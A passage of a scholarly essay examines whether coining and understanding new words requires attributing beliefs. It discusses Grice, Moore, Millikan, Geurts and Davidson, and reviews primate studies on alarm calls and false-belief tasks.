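Moore agrees with Grice that language couldn't have started unless speakers acted with communicative intentions and hearers recognised them. But he thinks this requires much less than Griceans have supposed. A speaker has to know how to produce a sign that expresses a goal and how to draw someone's attention to it. A hearer has to notice that someone is addressing her and work out what goal the sign serves. A toddler who catches her father's eye and holds up an empty cup meets Moore's requirements for a speaker without having to think about what her father believes.

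Bar-On finds even this too demanding, because Moore's speakers still have overt communicative intentions and his hearers still infer them. Both philosophers think that early communicators responded to each other's attention and purposes, but they differ mainly over whether a hearer works out a purpose or simply sees it.

Moore also claims that people used language to build the distinctively human kind of theory of mind, a tool that later generations refined. He compares it to arithmetic. Humans and other primates can judge small numbers exactly and larger ones roughly, but exact reasoning about larger numbers came with number words. The Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has no precise number words, struggle to judge quantities above three exactly. Moore thinks that a sentence such as "Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the cupboard" is a similar aid, since it can be true even if the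 chocolate is somewhere else. Such sentences would help people compare what two people think, nest one thought inside another, and work out how something looks from another person's position.

The experimental support for this is mixed. Newton and de Villiers had adults watch a silent false-belief story while repeating sentences they heard, and 18 of 31 failed to predict what the character would do. Only 6 of 35 failed in another group, who tapped out a rhythm instead. The difference suggests that adults use language to keep track of beliefs, but repeating sentences may just have put a heavier load on memory, since Dungan and Saxe later found that tapping at a fast tempo also disrupted performance. Moore also discusses a stroke patient who could still reason about false beliefs after losing much of his grammar. Moore therefore claims only that people normally need language to acquire the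 ability.

The history of words for belief bears more directly on creativity. In many languages, verbs for knowing and thinking come from verbs for seeing, hearing or saying. In Warluwarra, an Australian Aboriginal language, one verb means both "to hear" and "to think". Moore suggests that speakers extended words for things they could observe to cover states of mind. If so, people first talked about beliefs by using existing words in a new way, and they can't have relied on the kind of belief attribution that such talk made possible. The etymology fits this account but doesn't prove it, because people who already thought about beliefs but had no word for them might have extended the same verbs.

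### Commitments before beliefs

According to Moore, Geurts explains communication without appealing to communicative intentions at all. He holds that a speaker commits herself to certain courses of action in front of others. If Ann says that the mushroom soup is safe, others can expect her to eat it, and they can blame her if the soup makes them ill. They can judge whether she keeps her commitment by watching what she does, without considering what she thinks.

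Belief comes in later. Suppose Ann says nothing but serves the soup to her own children. People might report her as if she had said the soup was safe, because she is acting as someone who had said so would act. A phrase for what people say could so come to cover what they think too. The Aboriginal language Ungarinyin has a construction that means either "He says: 'I will cover her'" or "He thinks: 'I will cover her'".

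So at first, speakers attribute commitments but not mental states. A hearer still has to work out which commitment an ambiguous sentence expresses. Geurts thinks she can do this from how well each interpretation fits the rest of the conversation and from what has usually followed such sentences in the past. He sees "no reason to suppose that mindreading is the driving force of pragmatics", the study of how people interpret speech in context.

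Moore replies that young children don't know enough language to rely on coherence, and that they can learn a word after hearing it once, which makes a statistical explanation unlikely. In a study by Akhtar and Tomasello, an experimenter told two-year-olds "Let's find the gazzer", failed to open the toy barn where it was hidden, and turned to other things. The children still learned which toy was the gazzer, apparently by understanding what she had been trying to do.

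That is a good objection to Geurts's account of how children learn words, but adults who coin words have a whole language to work with. Ann can't use past correlations to interpret a verb she has never heard, but she can use coherence, since Ed's remark that Max has gone too far fits a habit she knows about. Coherence fails in the case of Max's sister, where everything Ann knows fits throwing teapots. A follower of Geurts might say that Ann should interpret Ed using what the two of them have accepted in conversation with each other, and they have never discussed throwing. But then Ann has to remember who has accepted what, which serves much the same purpose as keeping track of what Ed knows.

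### From Ed's verb to everyone's

Moore's and Millikan's accounts differ most clearly over a word's first use. For Moore, Ann notices that Ed is speaking to her and understands that his goal is to tell her some news about Max. She interprets "teapot" in light of that goal and thinks of Max's habit. She has attributed a goal to Ed but no beliefs. Once she has understood the verb, she and Ed can use it again for similar messages. Their friends pick it up, and a year later it has a conventional meaning. They say that a new employee has teapotted the chairman, meaning that he played his usual joke on someone far too important.

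Moore's explanation of the first step is incomplete because the same goal would fit any news about Max and a teapot. Ann still has to remember Max's habit to work out that the news is about stroking.

For Millikan, the sentence pattern and the noun "teapot" already have functions when Ed speaks, but the verb doesn't, because nobody has copied it from anyone. Bar-On quotes Millikan's view that an improvised sign means just what the improviser intends it to mean, so Ann may have to consider Ed's intention the first time she hears the verb. If Ann and her friends repeat it because it gets such stories across, it acquires a function. The fiftieth person to hear about someone teapotting the chairman can then take in the news as directly as news about the doorbell. Millikan explains very well how a coinage becomes an ordinary word, but her account of its first use is close to Grice's.

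### Functions and mechanisms

Włodarczyk's main objection is that non-Griceans explain what communication is for but neglect how it works. He relies on the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between four questions about any behaviour: what causes it, what its function is, how it develops in an individual and how it evolved. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, chickens perform a courtship display called waltzing even if they grow up in isolation, whereas black-headed gulls seem to need social experience to develop one of their displays. Both displays are signals to other members of the species, but this shared function doesn't explain why they develop differently.

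Włodarczyk thinks Bar-On overlooks this. Bar-On describes the benefits of alarm calls and other expressive behaviour, and classes them as communication without communicative intentions. But a call could bring the same benefits whether or not the caller meant to warn anyone. Włodarczyk adds that much animal signalling concerns only the sender and the receiver, while a baby who points at an aeroplane draws someone's attention to a third thing. Bar-On explains the change from one to the other by appealing to shared attention, which some Griceans also appeal to. Włodarczyk asks what expressive behaviour would contribute once somebody had explained how shared attention evolved.

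He criticizes Bar-On's earlier papers and a similar theory by Mitchell Green. He counts Moore among the Griceans and mentions Millikan only in passing, noting that the philosopher Kim Sterelny made a similar complaint about her theory of representation.

Włodarczyk is right that nobody can infer a mechanism from a function. But his point doesn't show that the mechanism is mindreading, and it is also a problem for Griceans, since he accepts that Grice offered no model of what happens in speakers' heads. In *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, Harris defends the Gricean programme and urges its supporters to investigate psychological mechanisms instead of debating intuitive counterexamples.

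Bar-On's later paper partly answers the charge, because it specifies what the animals have to notice about one another. It also records a reviewer's question about how anyone could tell whether chimpanzees represent each other's psychological states or merely anticipate each other's behaviour. Bar-On replies that this depends on the proper function of their representations. This reply appeals to function to answer a question about mechanism, which is what Włodarczyk complains about.

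Millikan's view holds up well for conventional speech, where a hearer who has learned the words and the sentence pattern may need nothing more. Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, use her general framework but reject her view of language. According to Bar-On, critics like them object that people regularly succeed in communicating with sounds and gestures that have no established meaning. If so, the innovative uses for which Millikan makes an exception are a substantial part of communication. Moore's position is the strongest of the four because he names a mechanism, the understanding of goals, that researchers can test for separately. They have done so by comparing responses to people who fumble food with responses to people who tease.

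### Goals and attention, or beliefs as well

Moore reduces what a communicative intention requires, but he still agrees with the stricter Griceans that hearers of new words must recognise something about the speaker's mind. They disagree about whether hearers must recognise the speaker's beliefs or whether goals and attention are enough.

Knowing a speaker's goals and what they were attending to isn't always enough to understand them. Suppose that Ed and Ann know nothing about Max's habits until they watch him, from opposite sides of a room, creep up on his uncle with a teapot. Ann can see that Max is stroking his uncle's leg with it. From Ed's side, Max seems to be pouring tea into his uncle's shoe. A week later, Ed tells Ann that Max tried to teapot a policeman. Ann knows that Ed wants to give her news about Max and that he watched the same event she did. From those facts alone, she would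 think he meant stroking. To understand that he means pouring, she has to work out how the scene looked to him and what he wrongly concluded from it.

Moore thinks that people probably need language to reason about how things look to someone else. He should therefore expect coinage to develop in two stages. People with little or no ability to attribute beliefs could invent and understand new words when speaker and hearer had seen the same things in the same way, but would make mistakes when the two had seen an event differently. If every innovation required belief attribution, such people should fail with both kinds of coinage. An experimenter could test this by giving the same hearers new words of each kind and a false-belief test. If some hearers failed the false-belief test but understood the coinages that relied on a shared view, that would refute the claim that innovation requires belief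 attribution, but not the weaker claim that it requires sensitivity to goals and attention.

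## Davidson's view that speaking, having beliefs and attributing them come together

Ed and Ann can use and understand a new verb without thinking about each other's minds, but both still believe that Max strokes people's legs with a teapot. Griceans and most of their critics take beliefs like this for granted and ask what else a speaker needs. Donald Davidson asked what it takes to have a belief, and concluded that only a creature that can talk with others and attribute beliefs to them has any.

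Bar-On contrasts Davidson's view with Grice's, on which thoughts come before meaningful speech and explain it. Davidson denies that either can exist without the other. He objects that nobody could work out the detailed intentions in Grice's analysis without also interpreting what the speaker says. An animal's behaviour might suggest that it wants food, but it is much harder to imagine behaviour other than speech that would suggest it wants its audience to recognise its intention and form a belief for that reason.

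If Davidson is right, a dog waiting at the door doesn't believe that its owner is about to come in, even though it is natural to say that it does.

### From belief to speech

Davidson argued for this in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and again, by a different route, in *Rational Animals* (1982). Looking back, Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, admits that the first essay left many readers unconvinced and that the second offers nothing like "a demonstration or proof". Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the argument from both essays. It concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so:

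1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. Therefore, anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

The first premise is plausible because other attitudes depend on beliefs. Nobody hopes to win a prize without believing that they might. Beliefs also depend on each other. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, points out that you can't wonder whether you are seeing a black snake unless you believe, for example, that snakes are animals, have no feet and are smaller than mountains. A creature that can think "this water is drinkable" and has the idea of "not" can form endless further thoughts, so Davidson takes thought to be productive in the same way as language.

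To support the second premise, Davidson considers what makes something a mistake. An earthworm that eats poison hasn't mistaken it for food, because the poison just caused it to eat. Only an observer would call this an error. But someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet can open the door, find none, and see for himself that he was wrong. Davidson thinks a believer must understand, even if he can't put it clearly into words, that his beliefs may be false. Understanding this means having the idea of a state that can be true or false, which is the concept of belief.

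### Two speakers and one object

The third premise says that this concept requires language. Davidson supports it with an idea he calls triangulation.

Suppose a solitary creature reacts the same way whenever a cow comes into view. Its reaction has a chain of causes, including the cow, the light reaching the creature's eyes and the activity in its brain. Davidson asks which of these the creature is reacting to, and he thinks we can't say what its beliefs are about until we know. The creature also can't step outside its own experience to check whether things are as they seem. Davidson compares this to doubting a messenger and having only other messengers to ask.

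Davidson then adds a second creature, which reacts to the same cow and to the first creature's reactions. The two creatures don't share eyes or brains, so the obvious common cause of their reactions is the cow. The name "triangulation" comes from surveying. As Ludwig explains in *Triangulation Triangulated*, a surveyor can find an object's distance from a baseline by measuring angles.

Davidson requires more than reacting together. Two dogs might bark at the cow and at each other without either treating the other as having a view of the cow that could be wrong. He calls this pure triangulation. He requires reflective triangulation, in which both parties speak and interpret each other, though they needn't speak the same language. Suppose Ed and Ann are walking at dusk and Ed says, "There's a cow." Ann, who can see that it is a boulder, has to distinguish what is there from what Ed thinks is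 there. Once she can do that, she can also understand that next time he might be right and she wrong.

Davidson's view implies that an animal could produce hundreds of apt new word combinations without speaking. Suppose a parrot that has learned "nut" and "box" says "nutbox" the first time it sees a lunchbox, and its keeper understands the word. If the parrot can't treat anybody as believing anything, then on Davidson's view it has no beliefs and didn't mean anything by "nutbox", and the keeper supplied the meaning.

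So such a parrot could not refute Davidson, since he would deny that it was using language. Ed and a naively optimistic Ann could not refute him either, because his claim is about what speakers are able to do, and he can accept that they often understand each other without using that ability. Anyone who wants to reject his conclusion has to dispute his premises.

### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

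The philosopher Colin Allen proposed a less demanding standard in 1999. According to Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, Allen thinks it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept, such as the concept of a tree, if the animal:

1. systematically distinguishes some trees from some things that aren't trees;
2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so;
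3. can learn to distinguish them better as a result of detecting those errors.

Allen argues that an animal can't detect its own error just by perceiving what is in front of it. It needs some lasting internal standard to compare with what it perceives. He thinks this standard deserves to be called a concept, and none of this requires language.

Allen says that his criteria are good evidence of concepts but don't define what a concept is, much as blood on a man's socks is evidence of murder. Parellada doubts the comparison because we know what murder is before we look at anyone's socks, whereas Allen is helping to decide what an animal concept would be. Parellada concludes that observations of animals can't by themselves settle the dispute between Allen and Davidson, although they can make one way of describing the animals more natural than the other.

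Davidson already accepts that animals learn, even complex routines. He replies that a creature could construct a map of its world without any idea that it was a map and could therefore be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates his point. It drives to where its map shows a doorway, bumps into a wardrobe and redraws the map. It seems to satisfy all three of Allen's criteria for having the concept of an obstacle, but few people would say it realised it had been mistaken.

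Yet Davidson's reason for demanding so much more is weak against Allen. He warns that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, we would have to credit earthworms with the concept of the edible, and sunflowers with the concepts of day and night. But Allen also requires the ability to detect one's own errors, and there is no sign that sunflowers have it. Many animals may fall between the sunflower and a person who can think "I was wrong". Davidson is surely right that thinking this requires some idea of belief, but he hasn't shown that having a belief requires being able to think it. When he says that he would "like to reserve the word 'concept'" for the more demanding case, he seems to be partly deciding how to use a word.

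Roskies similarly objects that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief". If having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test, the second premise looks false, because children of two and three typically fail the test yet say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". Some researchers think that infants understand false beliefs, but if they do, the third premise is false, because infants can't talk. If having the concept means only understanding that things may not be as one thinks they are, the second premise is easier to accept. But Roskies thinks that infants and some animals understand this too, which would make the third premise false. Both premises seem true only if the phrase means something simple in the second and something sophisticated in the third, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

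Roskies also considers a meaning between these two, on which the creature must attribute beliefs to others as states that explain what they do, but need not recognise false ones. She concedes that the evidence here is less clear and that this ability may require language. This intermediate meaning is probably the best one for Davidson. A three-year-old who tells her father that the "horse" he is pointing at is a cow may be treating him as mistaken, even if she fails the test with Maxi and the chocolate. But Davidson would still have to explain why a child must be able to attribute beliefs in this way before she can believe there is a cow in the field.

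### What surprise shows

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson tries to answer that question by appealing to surprise. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. If he is surprised, he says, he comes to believe that his earlier belief was false. Surprise would then involve a belief about a belief. He also thinks that anyone with beliefs can be surprised, so believers would need the concept of belief.

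Roskies replies with experiments on infants. In a study by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-olds watched an experimenter place a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar responses in monkeys. Roskies takes the infants' longer looks as a sign of surprise, more than a year before they have language. She thinks infants who notice that the scene doesn't match what they expected, and who trust their eyes over their expectation, have grasped the difference between belief and reality.

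Looking longer shows that something has violated an infant's expectation, but not that the infant has thought about the expectation. A robot vacuum cleaner also responds to a wardrobe in its path rather than to a map that leaves the wardrobe out, and it does so without thinking about the map.

But the same distinction is a problem for Davidson. A man who finds his pocket empty might think, "There was a coin here, and now it's gone." He would be thinking about the coin, not about his beliefs. If Davidson counts this as surprise, surprise doesn't require a belief about a belief. If he insists that real surprise includes the thought "I was wrong", he can no longer assume that every creature with beliefs can be surprised in this sense. Either way, surprise doesn't establish the second premise.

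### Does the concept of belief require language?

Triangulation leaves the third premise in doubt as well. Roskies sees no reason why two creatures would need speech to triangulate, when they could act together or communicate in some other way. Speech does help separate what someone believes from what he wants. If a man building a wall reaches for a stone that is too small, he may think it will fit or want it for something else, and his partner can ask him which. This makes language very useful for discovering what others believe, but it doesn't show that having the idea of a mistaken belief requires language.

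Roskies adds that I can't learn from another person that there is a world outside my mind unless I already take that person to be part of that world. Ludwig thinks triangulation helps little with the problem it is supposed to solve, and asks in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* how a second individual could help if a solitary one can't have thoughts about anything.

Davidson's defenders can reply that he never tried to explain thought in terms of things that don't involve thought. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, describes his view as non-reductionist from the beginning, and maintains that triangulation supports his claim that thought and language are essentially public. Steven James similarly reads him as giving conditions that are necessary for thought to emerge but not jointly sufficient. On this reading, a creature needs a partner in order to think, but this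 answer to Ludwig's question leaves unexplained how the creature comes to think.

### How thought could have begun

Bar-On's main objection is that Davidson leaves human thought with "no intelligible natural history". Every child starts without language and acquires it, and so did our species. If belief, speech and belief attribution each require the others, none of them could have come first and helped the others develop. Bar-On accepts, for the sake of argument, that infants and animals may lack thoughts like ours, but she replies that they could still have simpler states of mind from which such thoughts developed. She tries to describe these states in her own account of expressive behaviour.

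Davidson agrees that there is a stage without thought and a later stage with it, but says that "what we lack is a satisfactory vocabulary for describing the intermediate steps." Using words like "believe" and "intend" to describe an infant attributes too much to it. The language of physics could in principle describe every stage, but wouldn't explain how thought emerged, because it doesn't sort events into beliefs and intentions. He illustrates this limit with a drowsy man who is counting sheep with a few goats among them, and has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can still pick out each animal by its number, but he can't state any general truth about goats, such as that they have horns.

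Our lack of words for states between having no thoughts and having full thought doesn't show that there are no such states, and Davidson himself writes that there is "a continuum of cases, and little point in deciding just where thought begins". This makes his view more believable, but it also weakens the argument that animals and infants have no beliefs. If thought comes in degrees, a creature that can't attribute beliefs might still have simpler beliefs of its own, or something close enough to explain what it does.

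### What a creature would have to do

Davidson holds artificial creatures to the same conditions as living ones. It doesn't matter to him whether a creature was born or built, or whether it consists of flesh, silicon or, in one of his examples, reconstituted orange juice. To meet his conditions, somebody would have to show that:

- The creature has a great many connected beliefs and desires. To play chess, for example, it must want to win or at least understand winning, which takes a general idea of what it means to win at anything.
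- Its thoughts trace back to its own dealings with the world, or with things of the right kind. Davidson imagines lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognise his friends, but he denies that it would have thoughts, because it has no such history.
- An interpreter can understand it by watching how it responds to things they can both perceive. Davidson thinks that this requires some important physical resemblance to a person.
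- It understands that it can be wrong, as well as being able to adjust when things go badly.
- It interprets what others say and treats them as having beliefs that may be mistaken.

A conversation about something in plain view could give good evidence that a creature has beliefs and attributes them to others. The creature would correct a speaker who had misjudged the thing and, on another occasion, take back its own claim after finding that the speaker was right. Coining a clever name for the thing wouldn't be enough, because an interpreter would still have to find out whether the creature meant anything by it.

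## What vervet monkeys and apes show

Researchers must infer what an animal means by a sound from when it makes the sound and how others respond. They have argued longest about the alarm calls of the African vervet monkey. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published experiments from Kenya that made these calls the textbook example of meaningful communication in animals.

When a vervet gives a leopard alarm, others nearby run into the trees. An eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes, and a snake alarm makes them stand on two legs and scan the area around them. The monkeys might be reacting to the predator rather than to the call, so researchers played recordings of the calls when no predator was about. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, report that the recordings alone produced the same responses as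 the predators.

The playback experiments showed that vervets who hear a call can learn from it which kind of danger is near. A listener can learn this even if the caller doesn't intend to inform anyone, just as a person can learn of a fire from a smoke alarm. The experiments did not test whether the calling monkey is trying to tell others anything.

### Four readings of one call

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed ranking the possible readings of an animal's behaviour by their order of intentionality. Zuberbühler applies this scale to vervets in *Intentional communication in primates*. The table below applies the scale to a monkey that sees a leopard and calls. The last column gives an observation that would favour each reading over the one above it.

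| Order | Why the monkey calls | What would favour this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The leopard frightens it, and fear makes it call | |
| First | It wants the others to climb | It calls when others can hear, and stops once they are in the trees |
| Second | It wants the others to believe there is a leopard | It calls more to monkeys that haven't seen the leopard than to monkeys that have |
| Third | It wants the others to recognise that it wants them to climb | It tries to make clear that the call is for them, even if they have already seen the leopard |

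Only the third-order reading includes anything like Grice's communicative intention. A second-order caller would be satisfied if the others found out about the leopard another way.

It is hard to tell whether a monkey that calls wants others to climb or wants them to believe there is a leopard, because a monkey that believes this will usually climb. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, suggests looking for cases where the two desires would lead to different calls. Suppose that monkeys could respond to news of a leopard in several ways, such as climbing, freezing or gathering up their young, and that a monkey called whenever any of these would help. Wanting the others to climb would then explain only some of its calls, while wanting them to know about the leopard would explain them all.

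Vervet behaviour partly fits this. Monkeys already in trees also give leopard alarms, and not every listener runs for a tree. But we would see the same thing if monkeys called whenever a leopard frightened them, and Bennett holds that we should choose the least demanding explanation that fits the behaviour. Evidence for the second-order reading therefore has to come from callers that treat informed and uninformed listeners differently.

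### What callers take into account

Vervets meet part of the test for a first-order intention. Like several other animals, they often give no alarm when alone. This doesn't require much thought, since company might make a frightened monkey more likely to call, just as it makes people more likely to laugh.

Vervets don't seem to adjust their calls to what their listeners already know. According to Cheney and Seyfarth, a vervet keeps calling long after everyone in its group has seen the predator and reached safety. Some other monkeys look more purposeful. Zuberbühler describes male Thomas langurs that kept calling at a model tiger until every member of the group had given an alarm call too.

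Cheney and Seyfarth looked for second-order intentions by giving captive macaque mothers a chance to warn their young of danger. The mothers called no differently whether or not their young knew of the danger. If the mothers knew when their young were ignorant, they didn't act on it.

Wild baboons in Botswana bark in clusters that an observer could easily mistake for baboons answering each other. They give these loud barks while travelling through woodland, and the barks help lost baboons find the group. In an experiment, Cheney, Seyfarth and a colleague recorded almost 2,000 barks from 23 females. Of these barks, 92 per cent came within five minutes of an earlier one, but the earlier bark was often from the same female. 22 of the 23 females barked less after another female's bark than chance would predict.

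The researchers then played females the bark of a mother, daughter or sister in 36 trials. The listener barked within five minutes in 19 per cent of the trials, mainly when she was near the back of the group or had no other female within 25 metres. Her relative could use the bark to find the group, but the listener seems to have barked because she herself was at risk of getting lost.

Adult vervets also never correct the mistakes of the young. Young vervets give eagle alarms for pigeons and other harmless birds, and take several years to restrict the alarms to dangerous ones. Adults don't encourage them when they get it right either, and the young seem to learn just by watching. If adults realised that a youngster had mistaken a pigeon for an eagle, we might expect them to correct it at least occasionally.

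### Listeners and unreliable callers

Vervets are more impressive as listeners. They have two calls for encounters with neighbouring groups, a long trill called a "wrr" and a harsher "chutter", which females often give when the encounter turns violent. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played a vervet one individual's wrr when no other group was near, until she stopped responding. They then played her the same individual's chutter, and she largely ignored that too, although it sounded quite different.

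Monkeys didn't generalise in this way between leopard and eagle alarms. A vervet that had learned to ignore an individual's leopard alarm still responded strongly to the same individual's eagle alarm, so she hadn't just tired of the experiment or stopped listening to that monkey altogether. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets compare calls by what they are about as well as how they sound.

This is good evidence that a listener represents something like "another group is here". The result requires only that she has learned that this monkey's calls are a poor guide to where the neighbours are, not that she thinks the caller is mistaken or lying. People learn to ignore a faulty car alarm in the same way, without thinking that it has beliefs.

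Nobody has shown that vervets attribute beliefs, because listeners can respond to calls by learning what usually goes with each one, and callers do not seem to consider what others know. This does not prove that vervets cannot think about what others know, since a monkey might notice that another is ignorant and still not adjust its call.

### How much of the 1980 result survives

Rendall (2021), in *Aping Language*, thinks the evidence was never strong enough to justify its reputation. He points out that vervets also gave the alarm calls during fights within the group, that the calls blended into each other, and that listeners' responses were mixed. Only some of the main effects in the 1980 paper were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers counted others as significant using thresholds between 0.05 and 0.10.

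In a later analysis, Cheney, Seyfarth and colleagues confirmed that vervets use these calls in other situations and that the call types overlap in sound. They concluded that the meanings of the alarm calls "bear little resemblance to human words". Rendall describes this as recanting the original claim.

That is somewhat too strong. The conclusion he quotes also says that differences between the calls, "possibly together with additional contextual information", allow listeners to respond appropriately. So the calls may help a listener tell a leopard from an eagle, but she may also need to look around and remember what usually happens when this monkey calls. Rendall compares her to a parent who infers from the cry and the time of the last meal that a baby is hungry.

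Zuberbühler writes that researchers have replicated the basic finding in other species, while Rendall says that nobody replicated it in vervets. Both statements can be true, and together they support the view that some monkeys' calls carry information about the kind of danger, though less precisely than the textbooks suggested.

### The story of "kipepeo"

In *Why Animals Don't Have Language*, Cheney and Seyfarth (1997) use the vervet results to explain why animals don't talk. They argue that monkeys lack three things that children have when they say their earliest words: a rudimentary theory of mind, the ability to generate new words, and syntax (rules for combining words). They suggest that monkeys can't generate new words and don't have syntax because they lack a theory of mind, though they call this hypothesis speculative.

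In one example, a society has only two members, Mort and Stanley. Mort sees a butterfly for the first time and says "kipepeo" while looking at it. Stanley watches him and soon learns to associate the sound with butterflies. Many animals could learn such an association, since people teach captive animals artificial signs in much the same way.

The next step is for Stanley to say "kipepeo" himself. Cheney and Seyfarth describe two ways this could happen:

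- **By association.** Stanley copies Mort when they both see a butterfly. He finds that the sound gets a certain response from Mort, and it becomes a habit they share.
- **By attributing mental states.** Stanley recognises that Mort means butterfly by "kipepeo". He reasons that if he says it himself, Mort will recognise that he means butterfly too.

They concede that a word could spread by association alone, but think this would be slow and error-prone. In their view, a word would spread widely and efficiently only if speakers and listeners attributed intentions and beliefs to each other.

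This concession changes the claim from one about what is possible to one about speed. If association can spread a word slowly, a community without theory of mind could build up a vocabulary over time. Monkeys have had millions of years to do so, so their failure needs another explanation. The case of Ed and a naively optimistic Ann raised the same difficulty for the Gricean argument, since they could share a new verb by relying on memory.

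The story also depends on Mort making a new sound before Stanley can learn anything from it, and monkeys seem to find making new sounds very hard. Cheney and Seyfarth themselves describe an experiment in which researchers placed infant rhesus macaques with Japanese macaque mothers, and infant Japanese macaques with rhesus mothers. The infants learned to understand their adoptive mothers' calls, but they kept giving the calls of their own species, even where the monkeys around them called differently.

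Since these infants could learn what an unfamiliar sound meant, poor control over their voices is a simpler explanation for why they didn't produce it than a failure to understand others. Rendall notes that the brain's emotional areas largely drive monkeys' calls, with little control from the cortex. A monkey with so little vocal control wouldn't coin words, however well it understood its listeners.

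It is also unclear how much theory of mind the hypothesis requires. Cheney and Seyfarth accept that children start learning words before they can attribute false beliefs. They say children at that age understand where others are looking and what they are trying to do. So the hypothesis is about goals and attention, which is close to Moore's position, even though the story of Mort and Stanley mentions beliefs.

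### Why no syntax?

Cheney and Seyfarth doubt that monkeys lack sentences because their thoughts are too simple. Female baboons respond strongly to recordings in which a higher-ranking female seems to give way to a lower-ranking one, so they seem to understand who is doing what to whom. But they can't express this, and a vervet can't say whether a leopard is in a tree or on the ground.

They suggest that vervets don't realise that others may lack information they have themselves. A monkey that assumed everyone knew where the leopard was would have no reason to mention it. This plausibly explains why monkeys don't describe things, but not why they can't combine calls. The sight of a leopard in a tree might prompt a caller to give both the "leopard" and "tree" calls, and listeners could learn to look up when they heard the two together.

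Trained animals raise a similar doubt. Kanzi, a bonobo, could follow spoken commands containing nouns, verbs and modifiers about as accurately as a two-year-old. Dolphins trained by Louis Herman and his colleagues carried out commands that combined signs in ways new to them. This is productivity in understanding, on a small scale, and explaining it didn't require showing that a dolphin thinks about its trainer's beliefs.

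Apes have also produced a few possible coinages. The best known came from Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language. She signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. If she was inventing a name for the swan, this was innovative use. But Herbert Terrace and his colleagues objected in 1979 that she might have been pointing out some water and then a bird. We can't tell from a single occasion which reading is right. It would have been more informative if Washoe had used the same combination for a swan on dry land.

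### Apes and false beliefs

When Cheney and Seyfarth proposed their hypothesis, no experiment had shown that any animal could attribute a false belief. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017) explains that this changed in 2016. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues had shown apes films in which a man watches a character in a gorilla costume hide a stone in one of two boxes. While the man is away, the character removes the stone, in one version after moving it to the other box. When the man comes back to look for the stone, he has a false belief about where it is.

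An eye-tracker recorded where the apes looked as he approached the boxes. Of 30 apes, 22 looked at one of the boxes before he chose, and 17 of those looked first at the one where he had last seen the stone. The apes knew the stone was no longer in either box, so they weren't just looking at its real location.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested a simpler explanation. The man wore a bright green shirt, and seeing it again might have reminded the apes of what they saw when it was last on the screen, including which box held the stone. To test this, Krupenye and colleagues made a version with a green semicircle in place of the man and a grey triangle in place of the gorilla character. If Heyes was right, the apes should have looked at the same box as before.

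Only 22 of the 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of those 22 looked first at the box that held the stone when the semicircle left. That split isn't significantly different from chance, and Krupenye and colleagues conclude that memory cues are not enough to explain the original result.

The numbers support that conclusion less strongly than they might seem to. Fourteen out of 22 isn't very different from 17 out of 22. In the version where the stone changed boxes during the absence, 9 of 12 apes looked first at the expected box for the man and 8 of 11 did so for the semicircle, which is almost the same proportion. A smaller share of the apes looked at either box when there was no person to watch, and this is better evidence against Heyes.

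Krupenye and colleagues also leave open whether the apes represented the man's belief or followed a rule such as "people search where they last saw something". *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that apes as a group also passed a test based on helping someone rather than on eye movements. But chimpanzees competing for food have failed to take advantage of rivals' false beliefs. The evidence that apes track false beliefs is therefore serious but mixed.

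### Monkeys that expect nothing

Rhesus macaques usually fail false-belief tests. A monkey might fail because it thinks that a person with a false belief is equally likely to search in two places, or because it has no idea what the person will do. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues (2024) found a way to distinguish these explanations, using three studies with 419 monkeys.

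A monkey sat in front of a small stage with three boxes. An apple could slide between two of them, while the third stood behind a wall and never held the apple. The monkey saw a person watch the apple move from one box to the other. A screen then blocked the person's view, and the apple slid back. The person then reached into one of the boxes. The researchers measured how long the monkey looked, as Wynn had done with infants, to see whether the reach surprised it.

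A monkey that attributed a false belief to the person should have been surprised if the person reached where the apple really was. One that was unsure between the two boxes should at least have been surprised if the person reached into the third. In the first study, 148 monkeys looked about equally long whichever box the person chose. In the second, the person first saw that the third box was empty, which made it an even stranger choice. The 121 monkeys in that study still didn't look longer when the person chose it.

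In the third study, a control with 150 monkeys, the person saw every movement of the apple. This time the monkeys looked longer when the person reached into the irrelevant box, so they could follow the events and predict what a well-informed person would do. Royka and colleagues infer that once something changes out of a person's sight, monkeys may keep no record of what that person was aware of before.

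This fits an earlier proposal that monkeys form "awareness relations". *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2019) tested that proposal. Under this proposal, a monkey can register that a person is aware of something true, such as that the apple is in the left box. If the apple then moves without the person seeing, the monkey loses its basis for predicting what the person will do, but it doesn't think of the person as ignorant or mistaken.

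The results also suggest that the monkeys hadn't learned the simpler rule "people search where they last saw something", because a monkey using that rule would have been surprised by a reach into the third box, and these monkeys weren't. However, the control left the person's view clear, so blocking the view might have confused or distracted the monkeys in the other studies. Macaques also may not always fail, since Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that some looked in advance to where a mistaken person would search.

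### Telling someone who doesn't know

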